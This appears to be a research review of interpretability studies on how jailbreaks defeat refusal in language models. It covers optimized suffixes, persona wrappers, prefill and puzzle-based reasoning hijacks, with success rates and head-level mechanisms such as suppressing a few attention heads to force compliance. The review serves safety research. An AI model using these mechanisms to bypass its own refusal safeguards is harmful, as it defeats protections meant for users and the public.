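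But the neutral words recovered just as much. In this example, the suffix affected the 13B model less than the first model, but the 13B model still gave the harmful words no more importance than the neutral ones, whereas it had singled them out in the plain request.

The suffix makes up 19 of the prompt's 24 tokens, so an even split would give it 79%, which also makes its 63% share less striking. The swapped version, which has the same tokens in a different order, is more informative. Its share on the 7B model was 40% rather than 63%, so the suffix's influence depended on token order as well as length.

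A second example used a rewritten prompt with 130 added tokens. The wrapper's share fell from 67% on the 7B model to 43% on the 13B model, but attacks of this kind still succeeded on 56% of AdvBench requests there. The researchers also added up the differences in each token's importance between the two models across all of AdvBench. The totals confirm that importance varies a lot between models, but they don't show whether it shifts back to the harmful words.

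### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their attention can shift within both the prompt and the reasoning. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares 42 successful and 58 failed jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B. It calculates what share of the attention on the prompt went to harmful words, and does the same for the reasoning.

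Successful jailbreaks tended to have a lower attention share in the prompt and a higher one in the reasoning. In one pair of examples, the share in the prompt was 4.3% for the failed jailbreak and 2.7% for the successful one, while the share in the reasoning was 0.7% for the failed one and 6.8% for the successful one. The paper also reports follow-up experiments on two other small models to check whether the pattern is general.

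Comparing successes with failures is an improvement, but these figures have two weaknesses. First, as in the earlier studies, a longer wrapper lowers the harmful words' share of the prompt. Second, the researchers measured attention while the model was writing its answer. A model writing a harmful answer will naturally draw more on the harmful parts of its reasoning than one writing a refusal, so the difference in attention could be a result of complying. A model that complies also doesn't appear to lose track of the harmful subject, since that subject receives more attention in its reasoning.

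Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, used a measure that avoids simple dilution. They studied prompts that combine a harmful request with a harmless puzzle, and divided the weight on the request by the weight on the puzzle. Both weights have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels out:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{\text{request}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{puzzle}} e^{s_j}}$$

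If the request has an attention weight of 0.10 and the puzzle 0.30, and adding more text halves both, the ratio of request to puzzle is still one third. The ratio changes only if the attention scores change. On Qwen3-14B, it fell as the reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, mostly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. Dilution therefore doesn't explain why the model gave the request less weight relative to the puzzle.

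This is the cleanest measurement of a shift away from the request, but it doesn't show that the request's harmfulness matters. A model working on a puzzle may well attend more to the puzzle than to any other instruction. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless one would test this.

The table compares the five measures.

| Source | What it measures | When | Can added text lower it by dilution alone? |
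|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Average weight on verbs and nouns | During the answer | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Weight on the request, relative to the request alone | Just before the answer | Yes, but two experiments hold length constant |
| Lin, Li and colleagues | Effect of removing each token | When predicting the intent | Yes, but swapping the suffix's halves holds length constant |
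| Lin, Niu and colleagues | Harmful words' share of the weight on the prompt or reasoning | During the answer | Yes |
| Zhao, Fu and colleagues | Weight on the request, relative to the puzzle | At the last token of the response | No |

### What averages over heads leave out

An average over all heads can show that the request receives less direct weight overall, but not whether the heads that matter for refusal changed. The median attention rate counts every head equally, so a head whose weight on the request falls from 0.002 to 0.0006 counts as much as one whose weight falls from 0.40 to 0.12, because both have a rate of 0.3. But in the guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined, the top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the unsafe passage.

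Jailbreaks can also change attention heads in opposite directions. Yin and colleagues measured how much each of 416 heads in Llama-3-8B contributed to the refusal direction. During successful jailbreaks, 21 of the heads that normally distinguish harmful from harmless requests contributed less, and 17 contributed more. Most of the difference between the two groups came from the wrapper's tokens, while the harmful words contributed similar amounts in both. This suggests that the information heads take from the wrapper matters, as well as how much attention the wrapper draws away from the request. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also found localized changes in attention rather than general disruption.

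Measuring attention from the last token also misses information that reaches it indirectly. Wrapper tokens that come after the request can pick up information about it, and the last token can then get that information by attending to them. The last token's direct attention to the request may therefore understate how much information about the request it receives.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that detect harmfulness from a model's activations, to look for signs of harm at different points in a prompt. It focused on jailbreaks that the probe missed at the final token. In the 87 such prompts for Llama-3.1-8B where the researchers could locate the original request, the probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.998, but its score at the final token averaged only 0.174. For plain harmful requests, the final-token score was between 0.93 and 0.98. The model's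 activations therefore contained a signal of harm during the request, but the probe detected little of it at the final token, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The scores don't show whether a change in attention weights was responsible.

All this evidence comes from fairly small open models. Qwen3-14B is the largest chat model in which any of these studies measured attention on the request. Yin and colleagues made a preliminary check of their head analysis on Llama-3-70B, but had few successful attacks to analyze. Dang and colleagues used attention entropy in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but entropy doesn't show how much attention the request received. The puzzle-based jailbreak succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four proprietary models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but outside researchers can't read those models' attention weights.

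## Is the shift in attention what makes a jailbreak succeed?

Optimized suffixes do work through attention, since the model refuses if the last tokens of the prompt can't attend to the suffix. But this doesn't show that they distract the model, because the suffix could work through the information it adds rather than the attention it takes from the request. The evidence for distraction is weaker for role-play wrappers, where attention shifts about as much when the model refuses as when it complies. In several families of jailbreak, the model's activations also contain a strong signal of harm while it answers the request.

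### What would count as evidence

A drop in attention could be a by-product of a successful jailbreak, so researchers test whether it is a cause by intervening inside the model. In attention knockout, they stop one group of tokens from drawing on another by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. If the jailbreak then fails, it depended on the connection they blocked. In activation patching, they record activations during one run and insert them into another. If activations from a successful attack make a failed attack succeed, those activations affect the outcome.

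Researchers can also compare successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. If similar wrappers shift attention by the same amount in both, the size of the shift doesn't explain why some attempts work.

Knockout has a weakness as a test of distraction, because it changes two things at once. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention weight to the wrapper, 0.12 to the harmful request and 0.18 to the rest of the input. Blocking the wrapper leaves 0.30, which softmax scales back up to 1, so the request's weight rises to 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. The head's output now draws more on the request, but it also no longer includes anything from the wrapper. If the model then refuses, either change could be the reason.

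A cleaner test would keep the attention weights on the wrapper but replace its value vectors with zeros. The wrapper would then still draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, but it would supply no information to the attention head being tested. If the model still complied, that loss of attention would be enough to explain the jailbreak.

### Optimized suffixes

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used both knockout and patching in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and 1,200 suffixes that a search program had optimized for one harmful request each. They paired every suffix with each of 741 requests, which produced nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

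They sampled 1,000 of the successful attacks and blocked the suffix's path to different groups of later tokens. Almost all the attacks failed when the block covered the last template tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, but attacks failed only occasionally when it covered the opening words of the answer.

The suffix does more than produce a compliant first word that the model then continues by itself. When the team forced the answer to open with filler or an agreeing word, the knockout still stopped nearly every attack. It still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes when they supplied a whole agreeing phrase.

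The patching test used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack making the same harmful request. For each pair, the test took the attention heads' outputs at the last template tokens in the successful run and inserted them into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text hadn't changed.

Patching can mislead if the inserted activations only disrupt the model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that replacing a whole activation during a jailbreak with the average from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did using the average from harmless requests. Disruption is a less likely explanation for Ben-Tov and colleagues' result, because their patches made the model produce harmful answers that a separate grading model counted as successes.

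### The dominance score

Attention weights don't show how much a token influences the result, so Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. In a given layer, token *i* adds a vector *y<sub>i</sub>*, which depends on both its attention weights and its content. If *Y* is the sum of these vectors over all tokens, the dominance score of a group of tokens *T* is

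$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right) \cdot Y}{Y \cdot Y}$$

Suppose the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix (3, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the request scores 4/16 = 0.25 and the suffix 12/16 = 0.75. The scores of all the groups add up to 1, but a group has a negative score if its contribution points away from the total, and another group's score can then exceed 1.

The team compared optimized suffixes with random words, trivial facts, formatting instructions, instructions about how to begin the answer, and handwritten jailbreak instructions. All were about 20 tokens long, so length can't explain the differences. Across 30 harmful requests, the optimized suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind. In one example that the team traced layer by layer, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

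The handwritten jailbreaks did not reach this extreme level, although the paper elsewhere describes them as strong hijackers too. Some kinds of jailbreak therefore don't need extreme dominance to succeed.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. In the layer where this relationship was strongest, the rank correlation was 0.55 on Gemma2-2B and 0.62 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The relationship also appeared among attempts that the model refused. Dominance makes success more likely, but a suffix can dominate the last template token and still fail.

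Of the results for text-only models, these fit the distraction hypothesis best. The suffix's contribution dominates, the request's nearly vanishes, and cutting the suffix off brings back the refusal. But the score has the same ambiguity as knockout. Because the scores sum to 1, a suffix that adds a strong push toward compliance will lower the request's score even if the request contributes what it did before. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that they measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left open which directions it strengthens.

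### Role-play wrappers

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) set out to confirm a version of the distraction hypothesis and found evidence against it. In this version, which they call wrapper leakage, attention shifts from the request to the wrapper and biases the model toward compliance. They put 200 harmful requests into four kinds of wrapper, mostly personas and fictional modes, and added polite and direct harmless wrappers for comparison. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen2.5-7B, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 for Mistral-7B.

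The jailbreak wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The researchers also could not distinguish compliance from refusal by how widely the heads spread their attention, how much went to the attention sink, or how much the wrapper changed the queries, keys and values.

This result contradicts the comparison by Lin, Niu and colleagues, in which a reasoning model paid less attention to the harmful words in the prompt when a jailbreak succeeded. Gautam and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it used a fixed set of wrappers, which limited differences in length.

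This result doesn't contradict the suffix experiments, however, because Gautam and colleagues measured a different path: how much the tokens of the request attended to the wrapper. A token can only attend to itself and to earlier tokens, so a request can't attend to a suffix. The path that mattered for suffixes ran to the last template tokens. These measurements could have missed a difference there, or in a few heads.

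In a second experiment, each model answered one wrapped request 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B each refused sometimes and complied other times. Since the prompt never changed, the attention within it was identical every time, and the outcome depended on the random choice of words in the answer. The same shift in attention can therefore precede either result, though it could still make refusal less likely.

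Whether a jailbreak would succeed was easy to detect in the activations of Llama and Gemma after the first few words of the response. But by then the model may already have begun to apologize or agree, so these activations aren't necessarily evidence of an earlier decision.

In the third experiment, changing where selected attention heads attended, or scaling their output up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. Completely removing their output reduced compliance much more, while behavior on harmless requests stayed near normal. Some heads therefore help cause compliance, but the measured shift in attention doesn't explain how.

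Restoring attention worked better in a test on images. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) studied an attack that makes a vision-language model attend less to its safety instructions. It reports that adding 2 to the attention scores of those instructions, without changing the image, reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen-VL from 88% to 26%. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its weight before normalization by about 7.4 (*e*²), so instructions with 5% of the attention would end up with 28%.

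The paper concludes that the loss of attention was necessary for the attack. That may be true, but boosting attention to safety instructions this much could also make a model refuse when nothing has distracted it. The experiment also boosted attention to instructions, whereas the distraction hypothesis for ordinary jailbreaks concerns attention to the request.

### A few heads that matter

Some attention heads contribute less to refusal during successful jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues call these "adversarially compromised heads", and more than 60% of them are in the first four layers. The heads that contribute more, which they call "safety-aligned heads", are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

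To test whether the compromised heads matter, the researchers gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. They subtracted part of the direction through which each selected head contributes to refusal. The table shows how often the models then complied.

| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 compromised heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
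| All compromised heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Suppressing eight attention heads was enough to produce compliance without any jailbreak, and the comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. However, the intervention changed the heads' output, not where they attended, and it pushed directly against refusal. It does not show that real jailbreaks always weaken these heads, a caveat Yin and colleagues also make, or that they do so by distraction.

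The wrapper's own contribution to refusal is more informative about distraction, and it accounted for most of the difference between the two groups of heads. If a wrapper only took attention from the request, its contribution should be close to zero, like that of harmless text. Instead, the median contribution was about 1.5 standard deviations below the harmless baseline in the compromised heads and about 1.5 above it in the safety-aligned heads. The wrapper's content seems to push some heads away from refusal and others toward it.

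Signals related to harm also remained in the middle layers. When a jailbreak succeeded, average activity there was 44% lower in Llama-2 and 28% lower in Llama-3 than for a plain harmful request. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads during the attack reduced the remaining activity by another 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. This average ignores whether a head pushes toward or away from refusal, so it only roughly measures how much of the safety signal survives.

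The sample of successful attacks is small. It also mixes optimized suffixes, many-example attacks and rewritten prompts, so we can't tell from the results whether the same attention heads matter for each type of attack.

Two other papers suggest that jailbreaks change what the model does with the input rather than simply removing safety information. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing certain safety heads has little effect, while misdirecting their attention makes the model comply. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced how information flows through a model and found that larger changes in its route correlated with attack success (0.46), while suppression of safety features had no significant correlation. The 0.46 correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation and doesn't show that rerouting caused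 the successes.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can comply with a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or it can represent the request as harmful and still not refuse. Arditi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their refusal direction represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed this by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it.

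Harmful requests that a model had accepted resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the last template token. The first position therefore seems to encode harmfulness, and the second whether the model will refuse. The directions at the two positions were also quite different. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same.

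Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The team therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the normal answer from "Certainly" to "No".

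The refusal direction pushed the model to say "No" whether or not a request was harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues said this direction may mainly trigger the words of a refusal instead of representing a decision to decline. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong.

Different jailbreaks change the two signals in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the signals in successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the signals in a late layer of Llama, at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

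| Input | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Persona wrapper | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

When a jailbreak uses a persona, the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. When it uses code, the model hardly represents the harm until it starts to answer. For personas and reworded requests, the harm and refusal signals are both strong during the answer, but apparently too late to stop it.

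The reworded requests are puzzling because the refusal direction is active, which should make the model refuse if that direction controls refusal. Activity in a late layer may not have the same effect as activity in the middle layers, where Yin and colleagues found the direction that best controls refusal. The measurements are correlations, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reported that, in most of the models tested, harmfulness signals at the end of the instruction were significantly weaker during successful jailbreaks. Distractors and poems reduced the signal most, but they weren't the most successful attacks. This fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, under which the attacks that most disrupted the model's representation of harm should have worked best.

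Their harmfulness direction also caused refusals when they added it to harmless questions, so it may have mixed harmfulness with refusal. That would make their results easier to reconcile with those of Zhao, Huang and colleagues.

### A rival account: continuing the text

Models learn to continue text before they learn to refuse, so a jailbreak could succeed by strengthening the tendency to continue, even if the model's attention to the request stays the same. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an attack that places an instruction outside the user's part of the conversation. Models usually refused the same instruction when it was inside the user's part.

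They first used patching to find heads that affected the attack, then set each head's output to zero. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head, because it had been helping the model refuse. If the attack succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. The next table shows the results of multiplying the output of three safety heads or three continuation heads by five in Llama-2-7B, on three collections of harmful requests.

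| Collection | Attack success rate, unchanged | Stronger safety heads | Stronger continuation heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The two kinds of head have opposite effects, as the rival account predicts. But multiplying a head's output by five takes the model far from its normal operation, so the experiment shows that these heads can change the outcome without showing how much they contribute in an ordinary attack.

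The safety heads also had different functions in the two models Deng and colleagues tested. In Llama-2, they helped the model recognize harmful requests. Removing their output cut the share it identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing their output left recognition unchanged at 97.1%, and multiplying it by five lowered recognition to 44.6%. The researchers concluded that Qwen's safety heads mainly control refusal. This makes sense if stronger refusal pushes the model to answer "No" when asked whether a request is harmful.

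Kwon tested the continuation account more directly with a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The prompt comes before the supplied words, so they can't change its activations. A probe's average harmfulness score was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 for harmless ones.

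Here the model clearly represents the harm but doesn't refuse. That signal still has some influence. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and it refused more often when the harmfulness score was higher. The score separated refusals from other responses only moderately well, with an accuracy measure of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing.

Strengthening the harm signal can also bring refusals back. Kwon added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations during the answer, which raised the refusal rate to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test of timing, adding the direction during the first half of a short answer worked as well as adding it throughout, while adding it during the second half did almost nothing. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' suggestion that a signal appearing during the answer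 can come too late.

Kwon then stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the supplied words. Refusals rose by 21 percentage points, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens didn't have this effect. This is weaker evidence that the supplied words distract the model from safety than it might seem, because the same change also reduced harmful content in a base model, which has had no safety training. The share of the base model's answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control.

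The base model had no trained refusal to disrupt, so attention to the supplied words must have helped it continue them. Kwon concludes that most of the attack works this way, although a smaller effect specific to safety training may remain. None of the other knockout experiments described above included a base model. Including one in experiments on optimized suffixes would help show whether the suffix weakens a refusal or mainly supplies a cue to comply.

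### Which jailbreaks fit the distraction account

Optimized suffixes fit the distraction explanation best, because they have the most influence on the tokens where refusal forms and fail when those tokens can't attend to them. But Ben-Tov and colleagues' results are equally compatible with the suffix working as a strong cue to comply. "Hijacking" is a safer term than "distraction" because it doesn't imply that jailbreaks succeed by drawing attention away from the request.

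Persona wrappers fit the distraction account poorly because they also draw attention away from the request in failed attempts, and the harmfulness signal can stay strong while the refusal signal falls. Prefill attacks and the attack that Deng and colleagues studied fit the continuation account better. When a request is disguised as code, the model does seem to miss the harm at first, but the disguise could explain this even if the model attended fully to the request. Many-example attacks have not had a comparable causal test.

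Jailbroken models therefore sometimes fail to detect harm and sometimes detect it but don't refuse. There is good evidence of the second failure for persona wrappers and prefill attacks, at least in models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Drawing more attention to the request may not help much in those cases, because the model already detects the harm but this doesn't lead it to refuse.

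## How closely does the model evidence match the human findings on distraction?

The model evidence matches the human findings only loosely. Irrelevant text makes language models worse at harmless tasks, much as distraction makes people worse at judging arguments. But most of the research on models measures whether a model gets the right answer, not whether it agrees to a request. The most distinctive human finding, that distraction makes good arguments less persuasive, has no direct counterpart in the model experiments. Distraction also seems to account for only a minority of jailbreaks.

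To compare the model evidence with the human findings, we can treat a model's refusal as the counterpart of a person's objection. A trained model's dominant response is to refuse a plain harmful request and to help with an ordinary one. The human findings then lead to five predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| More distraction means more compliance with harmful requests | Acceptance of a weak case rose at every level of distraction | Suggestive, but no clean test |
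| Distraction reduces compliance with good requests | Acceptance of a strong case fell | Accuracy falls, but willingness to help is untested |
| The request is still understood while objections are lost | Doubtful, since comprehension suffered more | Fits persona wrappers, but not all jailbreaks |
| An unrelated task is enough | Flashing marks were enough | True for accuracy, not established for refusals |
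| Time to think restores resistance | Modest and uncertain | Helps with clear rules, inconsistent for harmful requests |

The prediction about harmless requests is the most useful because it distinguishes distraction from the rival account, in which a jailbreak strengthens the model's tendency to continue the text. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones. Under both accounts, a jailbreak wrapper will raise the 2%, so an experiment that uses only harmful requests can't tell them apart. The 98% will stay the same or rise if the wrapper pushes the model to comply, but will fall if the wrapper suppresses whatever the model would normally do.

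### Does more distraction mean more compliance?

A clean test would add increasing amounts of distracting material to the same harmful request without adding anything that encourages the model to comply. Existing experiments combine distraction with encouragement. When Hu and colleagues left more of a wrapper intact, jailbreaks succeeded more often, but the extra text was part of the jailbreak. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried many-example attacks on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Longer attacks succeeded more often on arithmetic tasks, but each added example also showed the model what the attacker wanted, so imitation could explain the result.

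Giarrusso and colleagues think overload weakens refusal by exploiting a model's computational and attentional limits, but their data don't show that more text works better. They collected 1,364 conversations in which students tried to jailbreak a 7-billion-parameter model. The successful conversations averaged 169 words, slightly fewer than the average of 177 for the whole set. The comparison is crude because the students used many kinds of attack.

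The clearest evidence that the amount of distraction matters comes from harmless tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models zero to ten misleading passages with each question. The models' uncertainty about the next word of the answer rose steadily as the number of passages grew. A less certain model might refuse harmful requests less reliably, but it might also refuse more harmless ones.

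### Does distraction work against good requests?

In an early study from 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school math problems and found that language models solved far fewer of them.

Lee and colleagues extended this idea to 11 sets of tasks, including answering science questions, searching documents and using software tools. They gave seven models 2,766 problems in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a misleading passage written to resemble the question. They removed any passages that might have helped. The table shows the average scores of four of the models.

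| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Random chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model did worse with every kind of distractor. However, the overall scores are harmonic means, which give very low scores a lot of influence. A random document appears to reduce the smallest model's performance by 64%, mostly because the model's score on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 10.2 to 1.7. With an ordinary average, the loss is about 25%.

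These results show that distraction harms performance, but they don't show the reversal that Petty, Wells and Brock found, in which distracted students became less willing to accept a good proposal. A model that gets a science question wrong has still answered it, so its mistake looks more like the poor comprehension that McGuire emphasized than like a loss of favorable thoughts. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, but testing for the reversal would require counting how often models decline ordinary requests with and without a distractor.

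### Does the model understand the request but lose its objections?

Attack success rates can't show whether jailbreak wrappers leave a model's comprehension intact. An attempt counts as a success only if the model produces the harmful content, which requires understanding the request. If a wrapper confuses the model so much that it misreads the request, the attempt counts as a failure, so comprehension will appear intact in the successful jailbreaks even if wrappers often impair it.

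Testing jailbroken models on tasks with known answers is a better approach. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) did this on several benchmarks and found that abilities mostly survive. Losses tended to be larger on tasks that need more reasoning, a need the researchers measured by comparing a model's accuracy with reasoning to its accuracy when answering directly. This relationship between reasoning and losses was stronger in more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, mainly failed earlier, while decoding the disguised question.

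The paper suggests that complex jailbreaks compete with reasoning for the same capacity. This idea closely resembles Kahneman's account of human attention, but the paper doesn't test it. A long or encoded question also gives a model more chances to make small mistakes, which add up over many steps even if the model has capacity to spare.

On comprehension, capable models fit the counterarguing hypothesis better than people do. Buller's meta-analysis found that distraction mainly reduced people's comprehension, whereas these models seem to keep most of theirs.

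Whether jailbroken models lose their objections depends on what counts as an objection. The causal experiments showed that a signal of harm can persist during a successful jailbreak. If that signal is an objection, the prediction fails. But a student can notice that a speech attacks fraternities without thinking of a reply, and a model may similarly recognize harm without objecting to it. In that case, the harmfulness signal is part of understanding the request, and the refusal signal is the objection. Persona wrappers would then match the prediction well, since they suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. Reworded requests wouldn't match it, because they do the reverse.

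Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier research on models with poor safety training. Many of these models correctly identified harmful prompts and kept a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning, but the signal dropped sharply just before the answer. They behaved more like a listener who thinks of several objections and gives in anyway than like one who never thinks of any.

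### Is an unrelated task enough?

The flashing marks in the tuition experiment had nothing to do with tuition and affected the students' judgment just by keeping them busy. Random documents and chat histories are the nearest equivalent for models, and they lower scores on harmless tasks.

Other studies have found similar problems. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that inserting unrelated math, coding and logic problems into ordinary tasks diverted a wide range of reasoning models from those tasks. Further training taught models to ignore the inserted problems. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) placed irrelevant cues in images. Models trained to reason generally mentioned these cues more often than the models they were built from, and more often in wrong answers than in correct ones.

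But in the image study, models often treated the irrelevant cues as evidence for their answers. Lee and colleagues found that distractors did more damage when they resembled the question, and that models wrote more reasoning in those cases. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers. This suggests that the models mistook irrelevant text for relevant text rather than running short of capacity.

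The attention weights are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, attended much more to the distractor when it got simple math problems wrong than when it got them right. As with the jailbreak evidence, this is a correlation, and the researchers note that a model may also attend to a distractor in order to dismiss it.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that random text is enough to bypass a model's guardrails. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They cite a drop from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of social bias, but their table lists 60.5 as the score with misleading passages. The score was 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random chat. Random text did have some large effects. On questions about a model's survival instinct, a random document lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5, although DeepSeek-R1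 stayed at 100. None of these tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests.

For refusals, the evidence is mixed. Replacing a wrapper with meaningless filler of about the same length made Hu and colleagues' jailbreaks less successful, so extra text alone doesn't explain their success. The puzzle-based jailbreak includes a second task and succeeds very often, but its wrapper does more than distract the model, so its success doesn't show that an unrelated task would be enough.

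### Does time to think restore resistance?

Companies that build reasoning models have good reason to hope that time to reason helps models resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some jailbreaks to models having to respond instantly, even in difficult cases, and presents a training method meant to fix this. Developers first give a reasoning model the text of the safety policy and have it write example answers that reason about the policy. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the examples, so that it learns both the rules and how to apply them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to answers in line with the policy.

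OpenAI used this method for its o1 models, which resisted jailbreaks much better than the earlier GPT-4o. One test tries many known jailbreak techniques on each harmful request and scores the model's safety only on the 10% of techniques that do the most damage. OpenAI (2024) reports scores of 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for o1-preview, 0.72 for o1 and 0.83 for o1-mini in the o1 system card, where higher is safer. The models differ in training as well as reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how much the extra reasoning time contributed.

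Zaremba and colleagues isolated the effect of time by varying how much reasoning they requested from the same model. On arithmetic problems containing text inserted by an attacker, attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks also rose almost steadily.

They then asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers tried those prompts at the other levels. The table shows the results.

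| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Breaking the model took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The middle levels hardly differed, and from level 3 upward, more reasoning gave almost no extra protection against existing prompts.

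More reasoning also did little against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. At every level of reasoning, this attacker got information related to the harmful request within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues think many of these answers broke no rule, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request. They think more reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't settle what a vague rule means.

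The results of later tests are less consistent. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 open models with their reasoning limited to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts with reasoning on and off. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports how an automated attack performed against GPT-5 at three settings. The next table converts all the results into the share of attempts the models resisted.

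| Source | Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | QwQ-32B, stray instructions in a text | about 35% | about 75% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, plain harmful requests | about 70% | about 70% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-8B, harmful prompts | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-32B, harmful prompts | 69.1% | 58.5% |
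| *Jailbreak-Zero* | GPT-5, automated attack | 86% (minimal), 77% (low) | 100% (medium) |

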